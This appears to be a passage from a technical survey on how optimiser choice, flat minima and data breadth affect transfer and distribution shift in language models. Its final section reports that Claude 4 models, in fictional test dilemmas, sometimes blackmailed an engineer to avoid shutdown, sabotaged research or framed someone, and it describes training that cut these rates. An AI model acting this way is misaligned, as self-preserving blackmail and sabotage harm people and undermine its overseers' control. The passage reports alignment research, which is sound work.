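The first training step in Puli and colleagues' data model suggests why. The average gradient for the shortcut is 8 times that for the reliable feature, and the shortcut input is 10 times as large, so after one SGD step the shortcut has 80 times as much influence on the prediction. After one step of sign descent, which changes both weights by the same amount, it has 10 times as much. If the shortcut input had size 0.1 instead of 10, its relative influence would be 0.008 after an SGD step and 0.1 after a step of sign descent. Compared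 with SGD, sign descent therefore reduces the influence of a shortcut with a large input but increases the influence of one with a small input.

The advantage may also depend on how gradually a network can learn the reliable feature. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that the complex rule in Vasudeva and colleagues' synthetic test is easy to start learning, because one of its inputs alone carries some information about the label. With a parity rule, such as XOR on many inputs, the network gets no information about the label until it combines all the inputs. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also finds systematic differences in feature quality between Muon, Adam and SGD when architectures and training budgets are the same.

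### When learning the strong direction first helps

The preference for strong directions helps when the label depends on them. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a noiseless regression problem whose inputs have one direction of variance 100 and 50,000 directions of variance 1. The label depends only on the high-variance direction. With 500 examples, fitting the training data exactly gives a test error of about 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best linear combination of the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples. One-pass SGD with a large step size comes within a logarithmic factor of this best combination over the range studied, although its training error is high.

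Whether the preference helps or harms depends on how well the strong directions predict the label in the target. Suppose SGD has learned only the strongest source direction, with weight a. Let b be the best weight for a predictor that uses this direction alone on the target, and t the target variance along it. Learning the direction changes its contribution to the target squared error from tb² to t(b − a)². This lowers the error exactly when b has the same sign as a and is more than half as large.

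In Puli and colleagues' data model, the shortcut is right 90% of the time in the source. Learning it first reduces the squared error on any target where the shortcut is right more than 70% of the time, and increases the error where it is right less often. A developer can measure the shortcut's accuracy on source data, but estimating its accuracy on the target requires labelled target examples or knowledge of which features remain reliable.

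## Language models with equal pretraining loss that transfer differently

In linear regression and small networks, two models can be equally accurate on the source and differ on the target because of how they were trained. The corresponding test for language models is to compare ones with the same pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct word. If implicit bias affects transfer, these models should perform differently on later tasks.

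Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, ran this test on masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who derived the minimax results for SGD.)

### Three ways to reach the same loss

Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on ordinary text. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore generated text from three sources with known probabilities:

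- A probabilistic grammar builds each sentence as a tree by expanding symbols at random. The later tasks, called A, B and C, are to identify the symbols at certain places in the tree.
- A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of hidden states, each of which produces a word. The later task is to identify one of the states.
- OPT, an existing language model, writes sentences using its 2,000 most common tokens. The later tasks are standard tests of sentiment and question answering.

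The lowest possible loss for the grammar is 3.196. All models that reach it assign the same, correct probabilities to source text, but they may compute those probabilities from different internal features. Linear probing, which keeps the features fixed, shows how useful they are for another task.

The first way to get models with equal loss is to keep training after the loss levels off. This raised accuracy on the later task by 1.6 percentage points for the grammar and 4.0 for the hidden Markov model. On OpenWebText, a collection of real web pages, a million extra steps raised accuracy on sentiment classification by 1.25 points. The loss on OpenWebText had not reached its minimum, so a better fit to the pretraining data may explain part of that gain.

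The second way is to use larger models, which at the same pretraining loss improved linear-probe accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three generated languages. A large network can compute the same function as a small one, for example by setting the extra weights to zero, so training could have ended at the small network's solution but did not. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore count this as implicit bias too. However, a wider network also gives the probe more features to combine, which alone may improve accuracy.

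The third way is to change the algorithm. One model had an additional training objective designed to spoil its performance on later tasks. Another was a hypothetical lookup table whose features are simply the correct probabilities. The results for the grammar were:

| Pretraining | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW) | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| With the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
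| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best pretraining loss and the worst accuracy on later tasks, so pretraining loss alone cannot explain success on those tasks. But the two alternatives to AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, are artificial. The comparison shows that poor solutions with low loss exist and that ordinary training avoids them, but it doesn't show that two ordinary optimisers would produce different features.

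The inputs mostly don't shift in these experiments either. According to the 2022 version of *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, the grammar and the hidden Markov model produce the same distribution of text for pretraining and for the later tasks, and only the label to predict changes.

### Flat minima

Liu, Xie and colleagues explain the differences by how flat the loss is around each solution. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. At a minimum, changing the parameters by a small vector Δ raises the loss by about

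½ΔᵀHΔ

If Δ is random with variance v in every parameter, the loss rises by ½v tr H on average. A minimum is flat if this trace is small and sharp if it is large. On the grammar, the trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the model trained with the spoiling objective. With v = 0.001, their losses would rise by about 0.004 and 0.010 on average.

In linear regression, H equals S for all weights, so all solutions are equally flat. A bias towards flat minima therefore differs from SGD's bias towards strong source directions, and can arise only in models whose curvature varies between solutions, such as networks with several layers.

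Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that SGD is biased toward flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss. Masked words can't be predicted with certainty, so the gradients stay noisy even at the minimum, and SGD keeps moving around it. A model with two parameters shows why this leads to flatter solutions. Let s be the position along a valley of equally good solutions, x the distance from the valley floor, and h(s) the curvature across the valley at s, so that the loss exceeds its minimum by ½h(s)x².

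When the model's probabilities are correct, the covariance matrix of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise across the valley has variance h. Each step adds γ²h to the variance of x and removes a share of about 2γh, so the variance settles at γ/2. The slope along the valley is ½h′(s)x², which is γh′(s)/4 on average. SGD multiplies this slope by the step size γ, so in each step it moves along the valley by about

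−(γ²/4) × h′(s)

This moves the model towards lower curvature. In the general theorem, the trace of H replaces h. The theorem assumes that the best solutions form a smooth surface, that every step uses fresh text, and that the step size tends to zero.

The drift is slow. Halving the step size quadruples the number of steps it takes, and averaging the gradient over B examples multiplies that number by B. According to the 2022 version, the experiments used batches of 4,096. They also used AdamW, which the theorem does not cover, although the 2023 version labels two runs as SGD. In those two runs, the trace fell from 22.8 to 7.8 for the grammar and from 3.8 to 1.3 for the hidden Markov model, and it kept falling slowly after the loss had levelled off.

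Flatness also correlated with accuracy across model sizes. On the grammar, increasing model size from 9 million to 950 million parameters reduced the trace from 19.8 to 12.6 and raised linear-probe accuracy on task B from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu, Xie and colleagues changed flatness more directly in a 330-million-parameter model. They pretrained it on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with and without two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which explicitly penalises sharp minima. SAM moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters.

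| Pretraining | Loss | Trace of H | Question answering | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With regularisation | 1.85 | 24.6 | 84.4% | 90.8% | 62.9% |
| Without | 1.85 | 34.9 | 83.0% | 89.5% | 60.2% |
| Without, but with SAM | 1.89 | 22.2 | 84.4% | 90.1% | 62.5% |

SAM recovered most of the lost accuracy despite a slightly worse loss. This is better evidence that flatness matters than the correlations are, though SAM may also change the features in other ways.

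### A case where the flattest solution transfers

Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that, for one artificial language, the flattest solution is the useful one. Each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and a one-layer transformer has to predict a masked bracket. One solution counts the visible brackets using two hidden units, only one of which is active at a time. Another combines many random features whose contributions partly cancel. Both have zero loss, but the cancellation makes the second more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so counting is flatter.

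The later task is to compute the difference between the numbers of right and left brackets in random strings. Most of these strings are unbalanced, so the input distribution does shift here. If the model is the flattest of those with zero pretraining loss, using the smallest output weights that fit n examples of the new task gives zero error with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is more than 99.9% for ten examples. The theorem assumes the flattest solution and does not prove that SGD finds it.

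### Why flatness can mislead

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in flatness. Suppose a model predicts uvx, the inputs have variance 1 and the correct output is x. The model makes identical predictions with u = v = 1 and with u = 10, v = 0.1. With squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. Flatness therefore cannot by itself cause better predictions. Liu, Xie and colleagues reply that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such unbalanced weights, because layers that start balanced tend to stay balanced.

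Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, avoided the problem by measuring adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, the corresponding trace is 2 for both pairs of weights. Even so, sharpness was a poor guide to accuracy under shift:

- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did worse on sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs.
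- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, error on one shifted test ranged from 45% to 95%. Its rank correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

The first result probably reflects the learning rate, or step size. High learning rates during fine-tuning led to flatter solutions but also changed CLIP's robust pretrained features more. A high learning rate can help or harm depending on the task, but it leads to flatter solutions in both cases.

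These measurements are of the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss after fine-tuning, whereas Liu, Xie and colleagues measured the sharpness of the pretraining loss before it. The findings are therefore compatible, but they show that flatter models don't always transfer better. Andriushchenko and colleagues also show in a simple two-layer model that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. One measure favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and another favours solutions with evenly sized weights.

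### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

Liu, Xie and colleagues found that training past convergence improved transfer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can also make it worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a science test. It performed about as well as the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

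A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. If the number of tokens per parameter determines when the decline begins, a model of that size would reach that point only at about 17 trillion tokens.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in data. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. Models with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned, both when random noise of a fixed size was added to their weights and when they were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Tuning that learning rate removed the problem on some tasks but not others.

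Their theoretical model is a two-layer linear network that learns a d × d matrix. Like SGD in linear regression, it learns strong components first. Learning a component of strength q removes q² from the loss, but the weights that represent it are then exposed to later changes. If every weight receives noise of variance v, learning the component changes the loss after the noise by

q(2dv − q)

For d = 100 and v = 0.001, learning a component of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Further pretraining therefore raises the loss once the only components left to learn are weaker than 2dv = 0.2.

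Fine-tuning in this model similarly adjusts the components learned in pretraining to fit the new task and leaves the others at zero. Under the proof's approximation, learning another component during pretraining raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning if the new task needs that component at more than twice its original strength. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays this harm but makes the model worse at the new task.

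Springer and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of Liu, Xie and colleagues, because pretraining on web text rarely converges. The two groups also measured different things. Liu, Xie and colleagues tested only the new task, while much of the damage in Springer and colleagues' experiments was to abilities the model already had.

### Learning-rate schedules

A falling learning rate γ may explain part of the harm from long pretraining. As in linear regression, training becomes unstable when the curvature along some direction exceeds 2/γ. In many networks, curvature rises during training until it reaches about this limit. Reducing γ raises the limit, so the model can move into regions of higher curvature.

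Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this in two language models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant until near the end of training and then reduced it. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply as it was reduced. In one of the models, SmolLM3, fine-tuning also damaged general abilities more at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The final learning rate also can't fully explain sensitivity, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small runs and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

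*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) varies the learning rate schedule directly. For each measure, the table compares a constant learning rate with the best of several decaying schedules. Mid-training is a further stage of training on selected data before fine-tuning.

| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
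|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 higher | 0.8 points higher |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |
| The same, with mid-training | 0.055 higher | 1.4 points higher |

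The gains from a constant learning rate are small, but they appear in all six comparisons, even though it always gave a worse loss. The decaying schedules also led to solutions two to three times as sharp. Across schedules, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71, based on only a few models.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing transfer at equal pretraining loss in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW or SAM and measured forgetting, the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning. After two 60-million-parameter models had learned a programming dataset equally well, pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM kept its advantage when they compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, so its slower training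 does not fully explain the difference. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting.

The formula ½ΔᵀHΔ estimates forgetting from how far fine-tuning moves the weights and from the curvature in that direction. It has the same form as the excess risk in linear regression, with H in place of T. It usually overestimated forgetting, but SAM and higher learning rates reduced the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning.

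A larger experiment applied SAM only during the last 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% on two mathematics datasets and by 35% on instruction following, but did not help on a music dataset. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model's average benchmark score was 42.9, slightly below the ordinary model's 43.2.

### Separating the optimiser from everything else

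Changing the pretraining optimiser can affect a model's performance on other kinds of text, even without fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon. The Muon model's pretraining loss was only 0.036 lower, but its loss was 0.25 lower on instructions, 0.31 lower on mathematics and 0.26 lower on code. This is consistent with a difference in implicit bias, but the comparison involves only two models, and their pretraining losses were not quite equal.

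A much broader survey, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), found hardly any such effect. It plotted the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on general text against their loss on other tasks, without fine-tuning. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, but changing the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, weight decay or model size had little or no effect. Models with the same data and similar pretraining loss should therefore do about equally well on the tasks tested.

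The survey suggests that, without fine-tuning, the bias of the usual optimisers matters much less than the data. This does not contradict the results of Liu, Xie and colleagues, because comparing output losses can miss differences in internal features. Their models with equal loss differed in those features but gave almost the same probabilities on source text.

Fine-tuning makes pretraining optimisers harder to compare, because the result also depends on the fine-tuning optimiser. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that, for the same amount of learning, models forgot least when the same optimiser was used for pretraining and fine-tuning. A model pretrained with AdamW may therefore look more robust than one pretrained with Muon just because both were fine-tuned with AdamW. When each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon's initial lead could disappear on mathematics.

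These experiments show that pretraining loss does not determine how well a language model adapts, and that optimiser settings can affect adaptation even when model size and data are fixed. They give much weaker support to the claim that SGD itself favours transferable solutions. The larger models were trained with AdamW or Muon, and SAM explicitly optimises for flat minima rather than favouring them implicitly. Changing the schedule usually changed the pretraining loss too, and in the public checkpoints the number of tokens and the learning rate varied together. Much of the evidence also concerns how well a model keeps its source abilities during fine-tuning rather than how well it predicts on a shifted target. A direct test would train the same network on the same data with SGD and with another optimiser, stop both runs at the same loss, and compare the models on shifted text before any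 fine-tuning.

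## How far the argument reaches for large language models

The theorems on SGD and covariate shift concern linear regression, and nobody has proved them for a large language model. Liu and colleagues state several of their assumptions explicitly, and the table compares the main ones with current practice.

| Assumption | Large language models | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model is linear in fixed features | Training changes the features | S and T change too, so nobody can compute the overlap in advance |
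| Squared error | Log loss on the next token | A similar formula holds near the best predictor |
| Plain SGD | Usually AdamW, sometimes Muon | The preference for strong directions is weaker |
| One pass over independent examples | One or a few passes over documents whose words depend on each other | The data contain less information than the number of tokens suggests |
| The initial error is finite | Spreading probability evenly over 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5 | None |
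| Extreme inputs are rare | Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare | Some guarantees become very weak |
| Source and target share a best predictor | True if the right continuation of each context stays the same | The argument fails where it changes |

Rare tokens restrict Wu and colleagues' theorem more than Liu and colleagues' results. Suppose each input marks one token and the rarest has a probability of one in ten million. The fourth-moment constant α is then at least ten million, so Wu and colleagues' theorem permits only a tiny step size. Liu and colleagues note that when w* has finite length, their results need only the weaker condition that the average of |x|²xxᵀ is at most a constant times S. Inputs that mark one token have length 1, so they satisfy this condition with a constant of 1.

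### Features that change during training

With fixed features, the source variance λ_i alone sets the pace at which SGD learns a direction. In a network with several layers, the pace also depends on how useful the direction is. To see why, replace each weight w_i by a product p_i = u_i v_i of two weights that start at the same small positive value. With noiseless labels and very small steps,

rate of change of p_i = 2λ_i p_i(w_i* − p_i)

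If w_i* is positive, p_i at first grows exponentially at rate 2λ_i w_i*. A direction with variance 0.1 and a best weight of 20 therefore overtakes one with variance 1 and a best weight of 1. In linear regression, the direction with variance 1 would close the gap to its best weight ten times as fast as the other.

This can help transfer, because the network learns useful directions that plain SGD would neglect. It can also harm transfer, because λ_i w_i* measures how well a direction predicts the label in the source, and a shortcut feature predicts that label well.

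Real networks also build new features out of old ones. A researcher can measure the variances of a trained model's features on source and target inputs, but these variances depend on the training run whose success they are supposed to explain. The premise of good overlap is therefore hard to test independently for a language model.

### Log loss and Adam

The usual pretraining loss for language models is called the log loss. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model computes their log-odds as wᵀx. If w is close to w*, the excess loss on the target is about

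½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where H is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over target contexts and p is the right probability of one of the tokens. This is the excess-risk formula from linear regression with H in place of T. The corresponding matrix for source contexts replaces S.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. Near w*, SGD is therefore slow to correct errors that affect only predictable contexts in the pretraining data. If errors in the same directions affect uncertain contexts in the target distribution, they raise the loss up to 25 times as much.

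The approximation is inaccurate when the model's error is large. If the right probability is 0.5 and the model gives 0.001, the formula yields an excess loss of 6.0, while the true value is 2.8.

Switching from SGD to Adam changes the pace of learning more than changing the loss does. Suppose each parameter corresponds to one source direction and label noise dominates the gradients. The gradient along direction i then has a typical size of σ√λ_i. Adam divides the gradient by this size, so the gap along that direction shrinks at a rate of γ√λ_i/σ per step, compared with γλ_i for SGD. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, SGD learns it 100 times more slowly than the other, while Adam learns it 10 times more slowly.

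Adam still learns strong directions faster than weak ones, but the gap is smaller than with SGD, which reduces the bias error on targets that vary along weak directions. Adam also fits more noise along those directions. At a constant step size, the noise variance of a learned weight settles at about γσ/(2√λ_i), compared with γσ²/2 for SGD. For λ_i = 0.01 and σ = 1, Adam learns the direction ten times as fast and ends with ten times the noise variance. Whether Adam helps on the target depends on whether unlearned signal or label noise causes most of the error. If the parameters do not line up with the source directions, Adam's rescaling mixes those directions and this comparison no longer holds.

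### When a new prompt is a covariate shift

For a language model, the input is the context and the label is the next token. A new kind of prompt is a covariate shift if the right next-token probabilities, given the context, are the same as in the pretraining text. Sums with unusually large numbers are an example, because the right answer does not depend on how often people write such sums.

The condition fails when the context leaves the domain ambiguous. Suppose 70% of the pretraining documents use American spelling and 30% use British. If the text so far fits both and the next word is either "color" or "colour", the best predictor gives "color" a probability of 0.7 and "colour" 0.3. On a target with only British documents, the right probability of "colour" is 1, so the predictor has a loss of 1.2 nats (−ln 0.3) on this word, and more data from the same source won't reduce it.

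More context can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the word "favourite" appeared earlier, and 99% of British writers but 1% of American writers spell it that way. The probability that the document is British then rises to 98%, and the loss on "colour" falls to 0.02.

This works in general. Let a domain make up a share π of the pretraining documents. The best source predictor gives any document at least π times the probability that a specialist for the domain would give it, so its total loss over the document is higher by at most

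ln(1/π)

For a domain that makes up one in a million documents, the extra loss is at most 13.8, or 0.014 per token over 1,000 tokens. Most of that loss can still fall on one important word, such as a yes or no at the end of a short prompt. The calculation also assumes a perfect source predictor. A real model may have learned the patterns of a rare domain badly, in which case the problem is poor overlap rather than ambiguity.

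Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and it changes which continuation is right. On the web, a question is often followed by another question, as part of a list, but a user who types the same question wants an answer. Better pretraining cannot remove this difference, just as more source data cannot remove the error from a changed relation in linear regression. Training on new examples can remove it, and sometimes a longer prompt can too. For example, if the prompt begins with several questions and their answers, the right continuation is an answer even by the standard of the pretraining text, which contains documents in that format.

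### Is it the breadth of the data?

Another explanation for successful transfer is that pretraining data are so broad that few targets are new. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this smaller drop: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a network for giving matching pairs similar features. The paper compared the models' effective robustness rather than their raw accuracy.

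To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They then trained the same image network on these pictures, once with captions and once with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend between source and target accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

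A second experiment kept the broad set of pictures and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues started with a network pretrained on 15 million Flickr pictures without any text. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. They compared it with a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions:

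| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures only, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or none. More than a hundred variations of the text prompts did no better than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. Earlier studies had already found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause.

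The models in these experiments were far less accurate than the original CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The experiments also compared the effect of breadth with the effects of captions and losses, but not with that of the optimiser. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made part of that comparison for language models in their survey, and found that changing the data affected the relation between losses much more than changing the optimiser did.

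Broad data might help only because they contain near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed images from a large web collection until the rest resembled the test sets no more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall.

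A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles instead, training CLIP models only on natural photographs or only on artistic renditions. It found that training examples in the target's style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance. Having some examples in that style therefore seems to matter more than having near-copies.

### How breadth and SGD's bias can both matter

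In linear regression, breadth and SGD's implicit bias are parts of the same explanation. If the source mixes several domains, S is the average of their covariance matrices, weighted by their shares. If the target is one of these domains, with share π, then λ_i is at least πt_i along every direction, so t_i/λ_i is at most 1/π. Breadth thus guarantees a minimum overlap between source and target, and SGD learns the directions in which the mixture varies.

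Suppose there are ten domains, and each domain's inputs vary only along its own direction, with variance 1. If SGD trains on one domain, it never changes the weights along the other nine directions. If it trains on an equal mixture of all ten, the source variance along each direction is 0.1, and after 100 steps of size 0.5 the average gap along each direction is 0.6% of its initial size.

The mixture also prepares the model for some inputs that no single domain contains. The model makes nearly the right prediction on an input that combines all ten directions, because it adds up ten weights that it learned separately. The mixture doesn't help the model on an eleventh domain with a new direction.

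This also suggests that the choice of optimiser matters most for directions that training only just reaches or just misses. Any sensible optimiser learns the important directions when the source and target overlap very well, and none can learn the weight of a direction along which the source does not vary. If the optimiser has little effect in experiments on very broad data, that is compatible with the theory, but SGD's particular preferences then explain little of the transfer in those experiments.

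### Transformers that learn regression from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyses a version in which the source, the target and the learned method are all known exactly. Each prompt lists several inputs with their labels and ends with a query, an input whose label the model must predict. In training, the inputs are Gaussian with covariance S, and the labels are a noiseless linear function of the inputs, with a new weight vector w for each prompt. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model cannot memorise it and has to learn a method for estimating it.

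Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified part of a transformer. They prove that gradient descent with extremely small steps, on unlimited prompts and from a suitable starting point, reaches the lowest loss that this model can have. If the training prompts are long, its prediction for a query q is close to

qᵀS⁻¹ × (average of yx over the prompt)

Liu and colleagues build their minimax estimator from this same noisy estimate of the weights. Training has stored S⁻¹ in the model's own weights.

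The formula determines which shifts the model can handle. With a long enough prompt, it works for any w, even one much larger than those in training. If the labels are noisy or depend on the inputs nonlinearly, the model still finds the best linear predictor. The query can also come from a different distribution than the example inputs. But with a short prompt, the model predicts zero for a query perpendicular to all the example inputs.

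The model fails when the inputs in the prompt have a different covariance matrix T. The average of yx is then about Tw, but the model still multiplies it by S⁻¹ instead of T⁻¹. If S and T share eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ_i and t_i, the weight along the i-th eigenvector is off by a factor of t_i/λ_i. For example, doubling every input makes the predictions four times what they should be, and the squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. Ordinary least squares would be unaffected by this change in the inputs.

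This is a covariate shift because the model's input is the whole prompt and, with enough noiseless examples, the same rule gives the right answer from the prompt in both source and target. But a single layer of linear attention cannot represent that rule because it cannot invert the prompt's covariance matrix, so no setting of its weights is best for both distributions. It fails in the way a line fitted to a curve does, and a different training algorithm would not prevent this.

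The length of the training prompts also affects the error. With 20 inputs of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, the formula for the trained model gives predictions only 66% as large as they should be, even if the test prompt is unlimited in length. That leaves 12% of the squared error. Training prompts of 100 examples reduce this to 3%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether broader training helps. They drew a new covariance matrix for each training prompt, with variances from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the limit of long prompts, the best single layer multiplies the true weight along each direction by a third of the prompt's variance in that direction, so it recovers the correct weight only where that variance is 3. Even on new prompts from the training distribution, a third of the squared error remains.

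Larger networks can benefit from training on varied covariance matrices. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on problems with 20 inputs, using either a fixed covariance matrix or random ones. The model trained with the fixed matrix did well on random matrices of ordinary size but failed when their variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random matrices improved the results for larger variances, although the models still fell short of least squares at nine times the variance. Every model's error rose sharply when the test prompt contained more examples than the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training never updated the parameters that mark those later positions.

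Other experiments give a similar picture:

- In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), where each prompt's w came from a mixture distribution, transformers coped to some extent when the researchers scaled the inputs by factors between 0.33 and 2, but not with much larger factors. The ideal method for the problem was less sensitive to scaling, so part of the weakness lies in what the transformer learned.
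- *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) recounts tests by Garg and colleagues. Transformers stayed accurate when the inputs were confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace, but became less accurate when the variances fell as 1/i² and there were more than ten inputs. The single-layer formula predicts this difference if the variances inside the subspace are the same as in training.
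- *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) drew the variance of each input uniformly between 0 and 2 for every training sequence. This made the transformer better at handling shifts, including ones well outside the training range, such as a variance of 4 for every input.

Training on a wider range of covariance matrices therefore helps only if the model can represent a rule that works for all of them. These results provide little evidence about SGD's preference for strong directions. In the single-layer case, training has already reached the lowest possible source loss, so the failure can't be due to directions that SGD is slow to learn.

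### Combining familiar skills

In a linear model, learning ten weights separately is enough to predict well on inputs that combine them, but there is no such guarantee for a language model. Ten familiar operations can form 1,000 sequences of three, and a language model trained on 100 of these may fail on the rest if it has not learned the operations as separate, reusable parts.

Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that leading transformers are still poor at solving new problems by composing familiar ones, and that developers compensate by training them on ever more environments and longer tasks. They propose improving the harness instead, the program that determines what each call to the model contains. In a recursive language model, the harness lets the model split a long task into smaller calls and combine the results. Each call can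 then resemble the training data even if the whole task does not. What the model learned on one task can carry over to longer tasks and to similarly structured tasks in other subjects.

In the regression theory's terms, such a harness changes the target distribution. It replaces one very unfamiliar input with many familiar ones, rather than making the model better at a given shift. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the positive transfer with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Hurley looked for the opposite effect, in which a model trained on one task combines results in the wrong way on another. The trained model never did this more often than the original model.

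Breadth may also be enough without a harness. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) finds that standard networks learn to compose tasks as data and model size grow, provided the training tasks cover the space of combinations well enough. This is again a coverage condition, but it concerns the parts of tasks rather than the variances of inputs.

### Behaviour trained after pretraining

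Developers use post-training to give a model values and habits that need to hold in situations the training did not include. In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of the models. The figures are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

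| Further training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests. It contained only conversations in which a user asked for help, whereas the AI in the tests had to act on its own with software tools. The advice data still matched the best test-like data with about 1/28 as many tokens.

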